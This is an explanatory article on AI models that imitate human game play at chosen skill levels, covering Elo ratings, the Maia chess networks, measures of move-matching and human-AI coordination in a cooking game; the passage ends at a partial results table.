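# Modelling how people play games: AI partners, practice opponents and benchmarks at chosen skill levels

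## Why AI that plays with people needs a model of how people play

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player since about 2005, and programs that taught themselves have since reached the same level in Go and shogi. Most of the research behind them aimed only to build programs that win. A smaller line of research tries to predict what a person, usually one of a given playing strength, will do in a given position, including the mistakes they will make. Researchers use those predictions to build AI partners and practice opponents for people, and to test other AI systems before people interact with them.

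The programs that win are often little help to the people who use them. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Maia-2* that players who compare their moves with those of a near-perfect engine can easily see how the engine would have done better, but not how a person could realistically learn to do the same. The University of Toronto CSSLab, which models human chess, has a related complaint that engines recommend the moves they would play, while an average player may need a different one. A move can be the best only because of a follow-up eight moves later that the player will never find.

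### Policies, values and search

A position that arises early in many beginners' games is enough to introduce the main concepts. Each side advances the pawn in front of its king two squares. White then brings the queen to the edge of the board, where it attacks Black's advanced pawn. A sound reply is to defend the pawn with a knight. A tempting reply is to attack the queen by pushing the pawn on the knight's file one square, but this loses a rook. The queen takes the first pawn, which is still undefended, with check, and after Black deals with the check, it takes the rook in the corner. Chess players call this a blunder, a move that sharply lowers the player's chance of winning.

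A policy is a rule that gives, for each position, a probability for every available move. In this position, a strong player's policy gives the pawn push a probability near zero, while a beginner's might give it 0.3. The value of a position is the expected outcome of the game from that point, with a win counting as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If Black wins 50 games out of 100 from some position, draws 10 and loses 40, its value for Black is +0.10. Value depends on who is playing. Losing a rook nearly decides a game between masters, but it matters much less between beginners, because the opponent may well lose a rook too. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Here, searching four half-moves ahead (push, capture, reply, capture) is enough to reveal the blunder.

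Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put these parts together in AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. A neural network takes in a position and outputs move probabilities **p** and a value estimate v. The search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits, and its visit counts form an improved set of move probabilities **π**. The training games come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. After each game, with result z, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

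l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. AlphaZero started from random moves and the rules of the game. After four hours of training it outperformed Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and lost none.

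A model can learn to imitate people if it is trained to predict their moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) kept an AlphaZero-style network but trained it on records of human games to predict the move the person made. It also left out the search, because searching made the predictions worse. A good imitation model of beginners gives a move a substantial probability if beginners often play it. The general technique is also called behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the situation as input and the person's action as the label. In chess, the Maia-3 model from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exact move played in 57.1 percent of test positions.

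### Ratings

Imitating people of a given strength requires a number for strength. The rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo assigns every player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the two players will score against each other. For a player with a lead of d points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. (This scale differs from the −1 to +1 of AlphaZero's values.) With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. With a lead of 400 points the odds are ten to one.

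*CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), course notes from the University at Buffalo, explains that the divisor of 400 was chosen partly for convenience. The US Chess Federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player rated 200 points above an opponent to score 75 percent. That score is odds of three to one, and the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477. Elo rounded this to one half, and 200 divided by one half is 400. With this divisor, a lead of about 191 points is enough for a 75 percent score.

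After each game a player's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the chess organisation sets. A player who loses to someone rated 200 points lower drops 0.76K points. A program can earn a rating in the same way, by playing rated opponents. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated at least 2,000 and found it largely accurate. However, it does not account for the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points, and it slightly underrates the weaker player when the rating gap is large.

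Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), an intermediate player in the US Chess Federation might be rated 1,200 and a local champion 2,100. Ratings on online sites tend to run higher, so a player rated 1,500 on a website is usually weaker than one rated 1,500 by the federation.

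### Competition and cooperation

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Such games have a minimax policy, which makes a player's worst case as good as possible. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the game is balanced, a player who follows this policy will not lose on average against any opponent, and that sound self-play methods converge to it. Real programs only approximate this ideal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that an agent that trains only against its current self can overfit to that one opponent, and that keeping older versions as extra opponents helps. Still, the guarantee explains why AlphaZero needed no knowledge of people, since an opponent's mistakes can only help it.

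When two players share a reward, mistakes hurt both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games, one competitive and one cooperative, in which the AI moves first and the person second. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against best play, and gets 7 because the person errs. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the branch where the best joint result is 8, assuming the person will find it. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

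Human error is only part of the problem, because a cooperative game can have several equally good solutions. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen where a narrow corridor runs in a ring around a counter. They deliver ten soups if they both walk the same way round, but only two if they walk in opposite directions and block each other. One self-play agent, trained with a copy of itself, learns to walk clockwise, while an agent from another training run learns to walk anticlockwise. Each delivers the maximum of ten soups with its own copy, so further self-play cannot improve either agent's score.

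If one copy is replaced with a person who walks clockwise with probability q, the clockwise agent can expect 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q soups, and the anticlockwise agent 10 − 8q. With a person who has no fixed habit (q = 0.5), both of these perfect agents drop from ten soups to six. Clockwise is the better direction if q is above one half, and anticlockwise if it is below. An agent can't learn q from the rules of the kitchen or from self-play, because q depends on the person. It also changes from moment to moment. If the person has just turned to the left with a plate in hand, q may be 0.95 or 0.05, and an agent with a good estimate can walk the same way and expect 9.6 soups. Such an estimate, a probability for each action in each situation, is a policy for the person, and a human-imitation model learns one from data.

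Carroll and colleagues saw much the same thing in a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their self-play agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. A convention is a shared habit that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and self-play agents develop conventions that nobody else knows. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents came to use a hint about the colour red or yellow to signal that the newest card was playable. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner never met in training.

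More computing power does not solve this. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even infinite computation would not guarantee that self-play produces good results with people in a cooperative game. For example, they say an agent that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. Whether self-play works does not depend only on the number of players, however. It has done well in six-player poker, where the players have little reason to cooperate. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives conditions under which such success can be expected. Policies from self-play carry over to new opponents if a game with many players is close enough to a collection of separate two-player contests with fixed total payoffs and also meets a stability condition. The two cooks' game is far from meeting these conditions.

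### What a model of human play is for

The most direct use of such a model is to choose actions that fit a partner. Carroll and colleagues put a model that imitates human players into the kitchen as the second cook, then trained their agent alongside it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for each soup delivered). The agent's goal was still to deliver soups, and it used the imitation model only to learn what sort of partner to plan for.

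AI can also serve as a practice opponent. The minimax guarantee is irrelevant here, because it protects the program's score, and a person who loses every game learns little. Chess sites have long offered weakened engines instead, mostly by limiting how many moves ahead the engine may search. Lichess, a free online chess site, offered eight such levels in 2020. Limiting the search makes the engine beatable, but many chess players have the impression that it does not make the engine play like a weaker person.

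A human-imitation model can also stand in for people in tests, as a human proxy. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, whereas a proxy can play thousands of games overnight. Carroll and colleagues split their recorded games in two and trained a model on each half. They trained the agent with one model and tested it with the other, so that it was not tested with the partner it had practised with. Their proxy could not adapt during a game, while real people learned to get out of the way of an agent that did not move aside. The researchers suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy.

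A good AI partner may not have to be trained on records of human games. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained AI cooks with varied self-play partners in many computer-generated kitchens. These cooks scored higher with 73 human participants than cooks trained by five rival methods. None of the five methods learned from human games, so the comparison doesn't show whether human data would have helped further. The cooks were also trained to predict the next state of the kitchen, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner, and one of the partners used to test them was a human-imitation model. A good AI partner seems to need some way to anticipate people, but how much of that has to come from recordings of people is an open question.

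### Why chess became the main setting

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set out three conditions for a game for studying these problems. AI must already outplay the best people in it, because a weaker program can hardly imitate the full range of human skill. The game must have a large record of individual human decisions, each with its context. The players in the record must also differ widely in skill, so that researchers can check whether a model matches both beginners and experts.

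Chess easily meets the first condition. For the second, Lichess publishes every rated game played on its site, and the collection now exceeds 7 billion standard games. Records of online chess include the positions, the moves and the time each player took. The volume matters because most positions occur only once, as the CSSLab notes, so a model has to generalise from similar positions instead of looking up what people did last time.

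The average rating on Lichess in 2020 was 1,525, with 5 percent of players below 1,000 and 10 percent above 2,000. Tang and colleagues found players there whose ratings differed by as much as 2,600 points. By Elo's formula, the weaker of two such players would score about one point in every three million games. The formula isn't reliable to that precision across so large a gap, but few other human activities have a measured range of ability nearly as wide.

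Ordinary chess is purely competitive, so it is good for learning how people decide but poor for testing whether an AI can work with them. Cooperative games can test this, but they provide less data on how people decide. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen layout, and no skill ratings for the players.

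## What makes a model aligned with human decisions

A program can win as often as a person rated 1,500 and still play different moves in most positions. Researchers can use the Lichess records to make a stricter comparison by checking, position by position, whether the program picks the move that the person picked. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg argue that imitating people should mean matching their individual decisions, because a person and an AI system with similar overall accuracy may still make very different ones.

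Image recognition offers a clear case. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether people and neural networks misclassify the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 75 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5 percent of pictures by chance alone (0.75² + 0.25²). Their measure, error consistency, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

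If the two observers actually agree on 70 percent of pictures, κ is 0.075/0.375, or 0.2. A value of 0 means that one observer's errors don't help predict the other's. People's errors overlapped with other people's well beyond chance. κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures in which shape and texture conflicted.

### Tests of weakened engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg knew of no measurements showing whether weakened engines choose moves as weaker players do, so they made their own. They drew 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating groups, from 1,100–1,199 up to 1,900–1,999, using only games in which both players belonged to the same group. They left out the fastest formats, the first ten half-moves (which many players know by heart) and moves by players with under 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions remained in each group.

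They then tested Stockfish and Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, on all nine groups. They limited Stockfish's search to depths from 1 to 15 and used eight versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. The table gives the group that each of ten engine versions predicted best. Leela's ratings come from an internal scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

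| Version | Best-predicted group | Accuracy on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1,900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1,900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1,900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 1,900 | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1,900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1,100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1,100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1,100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1,400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1,900 | 46.0% |

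Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves across all groups. Every version predicted stronger players better than weaker ones, with a difference of 5 percentage points between the 1,900 and 1,100 groups at depth 15. The strongest versions also predicted best for players of almost every rating, but accuracy did not rise steadily with depth, since depth 1 did better than depth 5. Leela's accuracy varied much more between versions but little between groups. Leela 2700 matched about 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

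An engine far stronger than a beginner predicts the beginner's moves better than a weakened engine does, probably because beginners are also trying to play well. Tang and colleagues point out that Stockfish, like most people, aims for the best move, so it matches a person only where both happen to find the same one. Many positions have an obvious good move, such as recapturing a piece. An engine that searches less deeply misses some of these shared good moves, and the mistakes it makes instead are not the ones people make.

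Suppose, for example, that a beginner finds the best move in half of all positions. A full-strength engine that always finds it will match the beginner's move 50 percent of the time. Suppose a weakened engine finds the best move in 60 percent of positions, independently of whether the beginner does. Both play the best move in 30 percent of positions. Both go wrong in 20 percent, and if they choose the same wrong move in a fifth of those cases, the weakened engine matches the beginner in 34 percent of positions overall. To match the beginner more often than the full-strength engine does, it would have to make the same mistakes as the beginner in the same positions.

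Deeper search improves predictions only slightly for weak players. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with depths 3, 9 and 15, accuracy on players rated up to 1,600 was 36.2, 36.0 and 36.9 percent. On players above 2,000 it rose from 40.7 to 44.6 percent. The pattern across ratings is therefore stronger evidence against weakened engines than the advantage of depth. If a shallow search made Stockfish play like a weaker person, some shallow version should have predicted 1,100-rated players better than 1,900-rated ones, and none did. Depths 11, 13 and 15 also had almost identical accuracy despite differing considerably in strength, so an engine's strength can change without bringing its decisions closer to those of any group of people.

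### Accuracy and probability

These tests used move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top-ranked move is the one the person played. This measure is simple and works even for an engine that outputs only a move, but it ignores the probabilities a model gives to all the other moves.

Suppose that in a given position 40 percent of players choose move A, 35 percent choose B and 25 percent choose C. A model that always picks A matches 40 percent of them, the highest rate possible for a model given only the position. A second model that picks moves at random with the true frequencies matches in 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 of cases, or 34.5 percent. It scores lower even though it is the only one of the two that describes how the players choose. Someone who practised against the first model would never meet B or C, which 60 percent of real opponents play. If researchers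 score each model's top-ranked move instead of a random pick, both models get 40 percent, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

*UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model that users steer with text, also reports "expected accuracy", the probability that a model gave to the person's move. This measure takes account of the probabilities but still favours overconfidence. In the example, a model that is certain of A scores 40 percent, while a model that predicts the true frequencies scores 34.5 percent.

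Log-loss corrects this by averaging, over all positions, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move played. With natural logarithms, the true frequencies in the example give a log-loss of 1.08, the lowest possible average. A model that puts 98 percent on A and 1 percent each on B and C gets 2.77, and one that puts 100 percent on A gets an infinite loss. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the log-loss. It equals the number of equally likely moves that would give the same log-loss, and is 2.9 for the true frequencies and 16 for the 98 percent model. Tang and colleagues' model, Maia-2, lowered average perplexity on real games from 4.67 to 4.07.

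Log-loss cannot be computed for an engine that outputs only a move. It is also an average, so a model can score well while predicting poorly in rare situations. *Otter* (2026), which presents a chess model that uses the clock and the preceding moves, reports that the model favours sensible moves even where the player makes a major error. The paper attributes this to blunders being rare and so carrying little weight in training. That explanation is convincing for the top-ranked move, which will seldom be a blunder. But log-loss still rewards a model for predicting each mistake at its true frequency, and a model with accurate probabilities will blunder as often as people do if it samples its moves. For players rated below 1,100, the person's move was among Otter's top five in 86 percent of positions.

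Some researchers prefer to compare whole distributions of moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions. They placed every move on a two-dimensional map, divided it into a grid and compared how the model's and the champion's moves were spread over the cells. Adding search to the adapted model cut its accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 percent, but also lowered the divergence between its moves and the champions' from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical distributions. They take this to suggest that accuracy misses something about style, but warn that the search and the map may have smoothed out the differences. The warning matters because the distribution is also an overall result, pooled over many positions, so a model can match a champion's general mix of moves and still choose a different move in nearly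 three positions out of four.

### How predictable people can be

In the example with moves A, B and C, 40 percent was a perfect score. Whether a given accuracy is good therefore depends on the best one possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 percent accuracy would be striking for the direction of stock prices and very poor for the motion of the planets. They call the error of the best possible prediction rule the irreducible error, and they measure a model by how far it gets from a naive rule towards that limit:

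completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

When a player has three moves to choose from, random guessing predicts the wrong move 66.7 percent of the time, and the best possible rule does so 60 percent of the time. A model that is wrong 62 percent of the time is 70 percent complete, meaning that it achieves 70 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, even though its error rate looks poor.

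Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error by looking up what people most often did in each situation, which requires many records of the same situation. Chess positions seldom recur that often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected more than a million positions that each came up over ten times, but almost all were from the beginning or end of a game. Tang and colleagues say that the ceiling on prediction accuracy must be far below 100 percent, because even the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position. The exact ceiling is unknown, so nobody can say how much a model could improve on the 57.1 percent that Maia-3 has reached.

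The ceiling also depends on the information the model has. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that any claim about irreducible error holds only for a given set of information. Each player in the example might choose at random, picking A 40 percent of the time. Or there might be three types of player, one that always chooses A, one that always chooses B and one that always chooses C. The frequencies would be the same, but in the second case a model given each player's type could predict every choice correctly.

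Real chess players seem to lie somewhere in between. Monroe and colleagues found that giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions along with the current one substantially improved its accuracy, but giving it 31 brought no significant further gain. Tuning a model to a single person also helps. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a way to guide search with a model of human moves, reports that earlier work gained 4 to 5 percentage points this way. The tuning required at least 5,000 of that person's games and was ineffective with about 1,000.

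### Matching a particular level of skill

High accuracy alone does not show that a model imitates players of a particular level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore want each model in a family to predict players of its target rating more accurately than players rated higher or lower. Their human-imitation models, called Maia, came close, as each was most accurate within two rating groups of the one it learned from. Stockfish fails this test at every depth. A peak is also weak evidence of imitation unless the accuracy is high. Early versions of Leela peak at the lowest rating group, but with an accuracy of only 26 to 37 percent.

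Models can also each be most accurate at their intended rating and still contradict one another. The model for 1,300-rated players may predict the correct move in some position, the model for 1,400 a blunder and the model for 1,500 the correct move again. Tang and colleagues call predictions monotonic if the probability of the correct move keeps rising with the rating. This was true of about 1 percent of positions for the separate Maia models and 27 percent for Maia-2, a single model that takes the rating as an input. They call predictions transitional if the predicted move is a worse one up to some rating and the best one at every higher rating. This was true of about 17 percent of positions for the separate models and 22 percent for Maia-2.

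This kind of coherence is useful for teaching because it suggests a realistic next step for a player, but it does not show that the predictions are accurate. A model could raise the probability of the best move by the same small amount with each step up in rating, in every position, and score 100 percent for monotonicity without matching how anyone plays. Tang and colleagues chose not to force Maia-2 to be coherent, because players at neighbouring levels may really differ.

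### Mistakes, thinking time and resignation

A model can predict the exact blunder a player will make, or only that a blunder is coming. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* states that Maia predicts the exact move more than 25 percent of the time even for terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 percent when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

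Half of the positions in that test were blunders, so guessing would score 50 percent. Blunders are much rarer in real games, so most of the network's warnings there would be false. If one move in twenty were a blunder, and the network classified 71.7 percent of both blunders and good moves correctly, only about 12 percent of its warnings would be right.

People also reveal how they think by how long they take to move and when they resign. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to predict both. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with those of real players, but were generally too short. Correlation doesn't penalise this, since a model that predicted exactly half of everyone's thinking time would still have a correlation of 1.

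The clock also affects people's moves, but the usual tests don't show this because they leave out positions with little time remaining. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tested those positions. In severe time trouble, a model without clock information played better than humans by about 0.15 pawns per move, while a model given the remaining time came within 0.014 pawns of the human level.

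Plain accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a model resigns when people do. In the test data of *Temporal Conditioning*, players resigned in 0.5 percent of positions, so a model that never resigns would be right 99.5 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead report that Allie resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the person did, and in 0.1 percent of those where the person played on. If people resigned in 0.5 percent of positions, about one in five of Allie's resignations would still come when a person would have continued.

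### Telling the model from a person

Zhang and colleagues define a human-aligned model as one that behaves indistinguishably from a human player. The direct test is to have people guess whether their opponent is human. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players each play eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents: a person rated about 1,136, the Maia model for 1,100-rated players, Stockfish at skill level 4 of 20, and Stockfish at full strength. The players usually recognised full-strength Stockfish and often took Maia for a person. They called the weakened Stockfish's moves "strange" relatively often, which agrees with the move-matching tests, although those tests used a different method of weakening.

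A test like this covers a whole game, including anything the separate measures miss. But its outcome depends on what the judges expect of people and computers, and on what they are allowed to see. Eisma and colleagues had every opponent move after 10 seconds, so thinking time gave no clue, and one person represented all human players. Judges can also be wrong about what they see. People who played Allie complained that it blundered late in the game, but its predictions of human moves were most accurate in that phase. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their impressions.

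Statistics on whole games could supplement other measures of alignment. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) treated the pieces on the board as a network linked by attacks and defences, and measured tension by how densely connected the network was after each half-move. Tension peaked higher in grandmasters' games and then fell faster, whereas top engines sustained it for longer. Researchers could use the same statistic to check whether a human-imitation model simplifies the position when people would over a full game.

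### Matching a player or serving one

All these measures compare a model's behaviour with a person's. They don't measure whether the model helps, which depends on what the person wants from it. In the opening described earlier, a beginner attacks the enemy queen with a pawn and loses a rook. A good human-imitation model gives that pawn move a high probability, but the move would be terrible advice. Stockfish is poor at predicting what the beginner will do, but it would recommend defending the pawn, which is more useful to a beginner who wants to win. If the beginner wants a realistic sparring partner instead, the imitation model is more useful.

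McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call their aim alignment because an algorithm that approaches problems very differently from people can be hard to learn from, and even dangerous to follow. They see a model of what people actually do as a basic step towards systems that can teach people or work with them. In a cooking game, for example, a player who can't tell which way a partner will turn is a bad partner, even if both want to deliver soup. Modelling moves is also more practical than modelling goals, because researchers can check a predicted move against a record of the game, but the record doesn't show what the player wanted.

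The objection is that "alignment" normally suggests an AI that pursues what people want, whereas an imitation model is trained to copy what players do, including mistakes they would rather have avoided.

A model that matches people's moves may still be a shallow description of how they play. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers trained to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state were about 96 percent accurate at every rating setting. So at the novice setting Maia-2 still represented the threats that its moves ignored. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings,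 the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

These concepts can all be read off the current board, so the result may not extend to plans several moves long. Tang and colleagues had found that Maia-2's overall evaluation of which side is better does improve with the rating setting. Still, a model can make a novice's mistakes while having knowledge that the novice lacks. This hardly matters for a practice opponent, but Jiao and colleagues argue that it matters for a simulated student, which should match what a learner knows. They also argue that a tutor needs a different test, because it should keep its expert knowledge and adapt its explanations.

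It is reasonable to call a model "aligned" because it matches human behaviour if the model is an opponent or a test partner, which is meant to act as people do. The word is misleading for an adviser, because the move a weak player is most likely to make is sometimes the one the player most needs to be warned against.

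## Predicting the moves of players at a chosen skill level

The simplest way to imitate players of many strengths is to train a separate network on the games of each rating group. Newer models use skill conditioning, in which a single network receives a rating as an input and imitates players of that rating. These models differ in where the rating enters the network and in what other information the network receives about the game, such as the previous moves and the time left on the clock.

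### Nine separate networks

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took the simple approach with Maia in 2020. They sorted Lichess games into the same nine rating groups they used for testing and trained a separate network for each group on 12 million games from that group. The networks are convolutional, a type common in image recognition. Each layer slides small filters across the board to detect local patterns, and later layers combine these into larger ones. A network receives the current position and the previous 12 half-moves but no rating, so the network for 1,500-rated players imitates that level only because all its training games come from it.

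Every Maia network predicted human moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela on all nine groups. Accuracy peaked at 50.8 percent for the network for 1,100-rated players and 52.9 percent for the one for 1,900-rated players. The lowest accuracy, when the 1,900 network predicted the moves of 1,100-rated players, was 46 percent, as high as any engine's accuracy on any group. Including past moves raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while adding a short search lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

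A drawback of separate networks is that much of the disagreement between those for neighbouring ratings is probably noise, since each network learned from different games and ended its training with somewhat different parameters. The networks for 1,100 and 1,900 chose different top moves in 35 percent of positions, but those for 1,100 and 1,300 did so in 21 percent. If skill alone caused these disagreements, one would expect a gap of 200 points to produce far fewer of them than a gap of 800. Noise would also explain why the predictions for one position can switch from a good move to a blunder and back as the rating rises.

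In principle, a Maia network could also be used to predict when a blunder is likely, because it gives a probability to every bad move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried this with their move models, but a network built to predict blunders did far better. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. It was 4 points more accurate with extra information besides the board. The extra information included an engine's evaluation of the position, so the gain does not measure how much the players' ratings help.

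The researchers also used the recurring positions mentioned earlier to train networks to predict the mistakes of groups of players, specifically whether over 10 percent of the people who faced a position had blundered in it. The best network was right 76.9 percent of the time. Group behaviour may be easier to predict because averaging removes some of the randomness in individual choices. However, few of these positions come from the middle of a game, which could explain part of the difference.

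### One network that takes both ratings

Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with a single one, Maia-2. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above, and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category. Each prediction uses one embedding for the player to move and one for the opponent. The original Maia could not account for the opponent's strength, because it learned only from games between players in the same rating group.

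In Maia-2, convolutional layers first turn the position into eight feature maps. Each map is an 8 × 8 grid that records where on the board some learned pattern is present. The ratings enter only in the next stage, which uses attention, the central mechanism in today's language models. Attention works on tokens, the units into which a network divides its input, and in Maia-2 each feature map is a token.

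The network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query **q** with another token's key **k** gives a score, and the higher the score, the more of the other token's value the first one takes in. Maia-2 adds a term for the two ratings to every query:

**q*** = **q** + **W**(**e**ₚ, **e**ₒ)

Here **e**ₚ and **e**ₒ are the embeddings of the player and the opponent, and **W** is a learned matrix. The score for a feature map with key **k** then becomes

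**q*** · **k** = **q** · **k** + **W**(**e**ₚ, **e**ₒ) · **k**

The added term depends on both the ratings and the feature map, so the ratings raise or lower the influence of particular patterns on the board. Suppose two maps have equal scores, so each gets half of the attention. If the ratings add 1 to one map's scaled score, its share rises to e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent.

Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games and gave extra weight to games between players of unequal strength. Averaged over three skill bands, it correctly predicted 53.25 percent of players' moves, compared with 51.39 percent for the best single Maia network. This comparison slightly favours Maia-2, because the nine Maia networks are meant for players at different skill levels. Using the best Maia network for each band raises the Maia average to 52.43 percent and reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 percentage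 points.

The larger improvement is in coherence, since Maia-2's predictions contradict one another from level to level far less often than those of the separate networks. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 percent. The 1,100 and 1,900 Maia networks disagreed 35 percent of the time, although on different test positions. Maia-2's lower figure would be expected if part of that disagreement was noise.

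### Squares as tokens

Each token in Maia-2 describes a pattern across the whole board. For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues used the 64 squares as tokens. For each square, 12 numbers record which of the 12 kinds of piece (six types in two colours) stands there, if any. The network receives these numbers for the current position and the seven before it, 96 in all, plus two rating embeddings of 128 numbers each, for a total of 352 per square. The ratings therefore enter at the first layer, instead of after the network has processed the board.

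Attention has no built-in information about where the tokens are. Language models usually supply it as the distance between words, but distance is a poor guide in chess. Two opposite corners are as far apart as squares can be, yet a bishop can cross from one to the other in a single move. This matters only if there is a bishop to make the move, and if no other piece stands in the way. Maia-3 therefore adds a bias to the score between any two squares i and j, and calculates it afresh for every position:

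score = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ(position)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. To find the biases, the network first compresses the whole board into a short vector. It uses this vector to mix a set of learned templates, each of which is a 64 × 64 grid with one number for every pair of squares. The largest Maia-3 has 128 templates. Attention runs several times in parallel, in what are called heads, and each head gets its own mix.

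Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which White has a rook on c1. The dot products give high scores to important pieces all over the board, and the biases give high scores to squares that are a rook's move away. Their sum directs attention from the rook's square to a black knight on c5 that can't safely move. In a related network trained for strong play, one head's biases covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement late in the game, when kings become active.

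Small networks of about 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 55.4 percent accuracy with this adaptive bias, compared with 54.7 and 54.6 percent with two standard ways of supplying position information. Even a network with 3 million parameters reached 54.8 percent with the adaptive bias.

Maia-3 also handles ratings differently. Instead of learning a separate embedding for each category, it learns one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5,000, and places every other rating on the straight line between them. For a rating k,

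**e**ₖ = γ**e**_weak + (1 − γ)**e**_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A player rated 1,500 has γ = 0.7, so their embedding is 70 percent the weak embedding and 30 percent the strong one. For a player rated 1,600, the shares are 68 and 32 percent. Maia-3 avoids two problems with Maia-2, which gives the same embedding to players rated 2,000 and 2,800 but different ones to players rated 1,499 and 1,500.

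Tang and colleagues chose categories because play does not change in proportion to rating. The straight line still allows for this, since the later layers can turn equal steps in rating into unequal changes in play. But it contains no more information than the rating itself, and Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that feeding in the plain number would work equally well. They prefer embeddings because these could later represent something other than strength, such as one person's style. Few human ratings come near 5,000, so the strong end of the line is an extrapolation, and the games provide no evidence of whether the model's play there is realistic.

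### Results on a shared test

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, because the researchers test on games from different years and of different lengths, and leave out different moves. The fairest comparison uses a set of 884,049 positions that the developers of Allie assembled. They come from Lichess blitz games of 2022, in which each player has about three to eight minutes for the whole game. The set excludes the opening moves and everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds. Monroe and colleagues report these results, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points:

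| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
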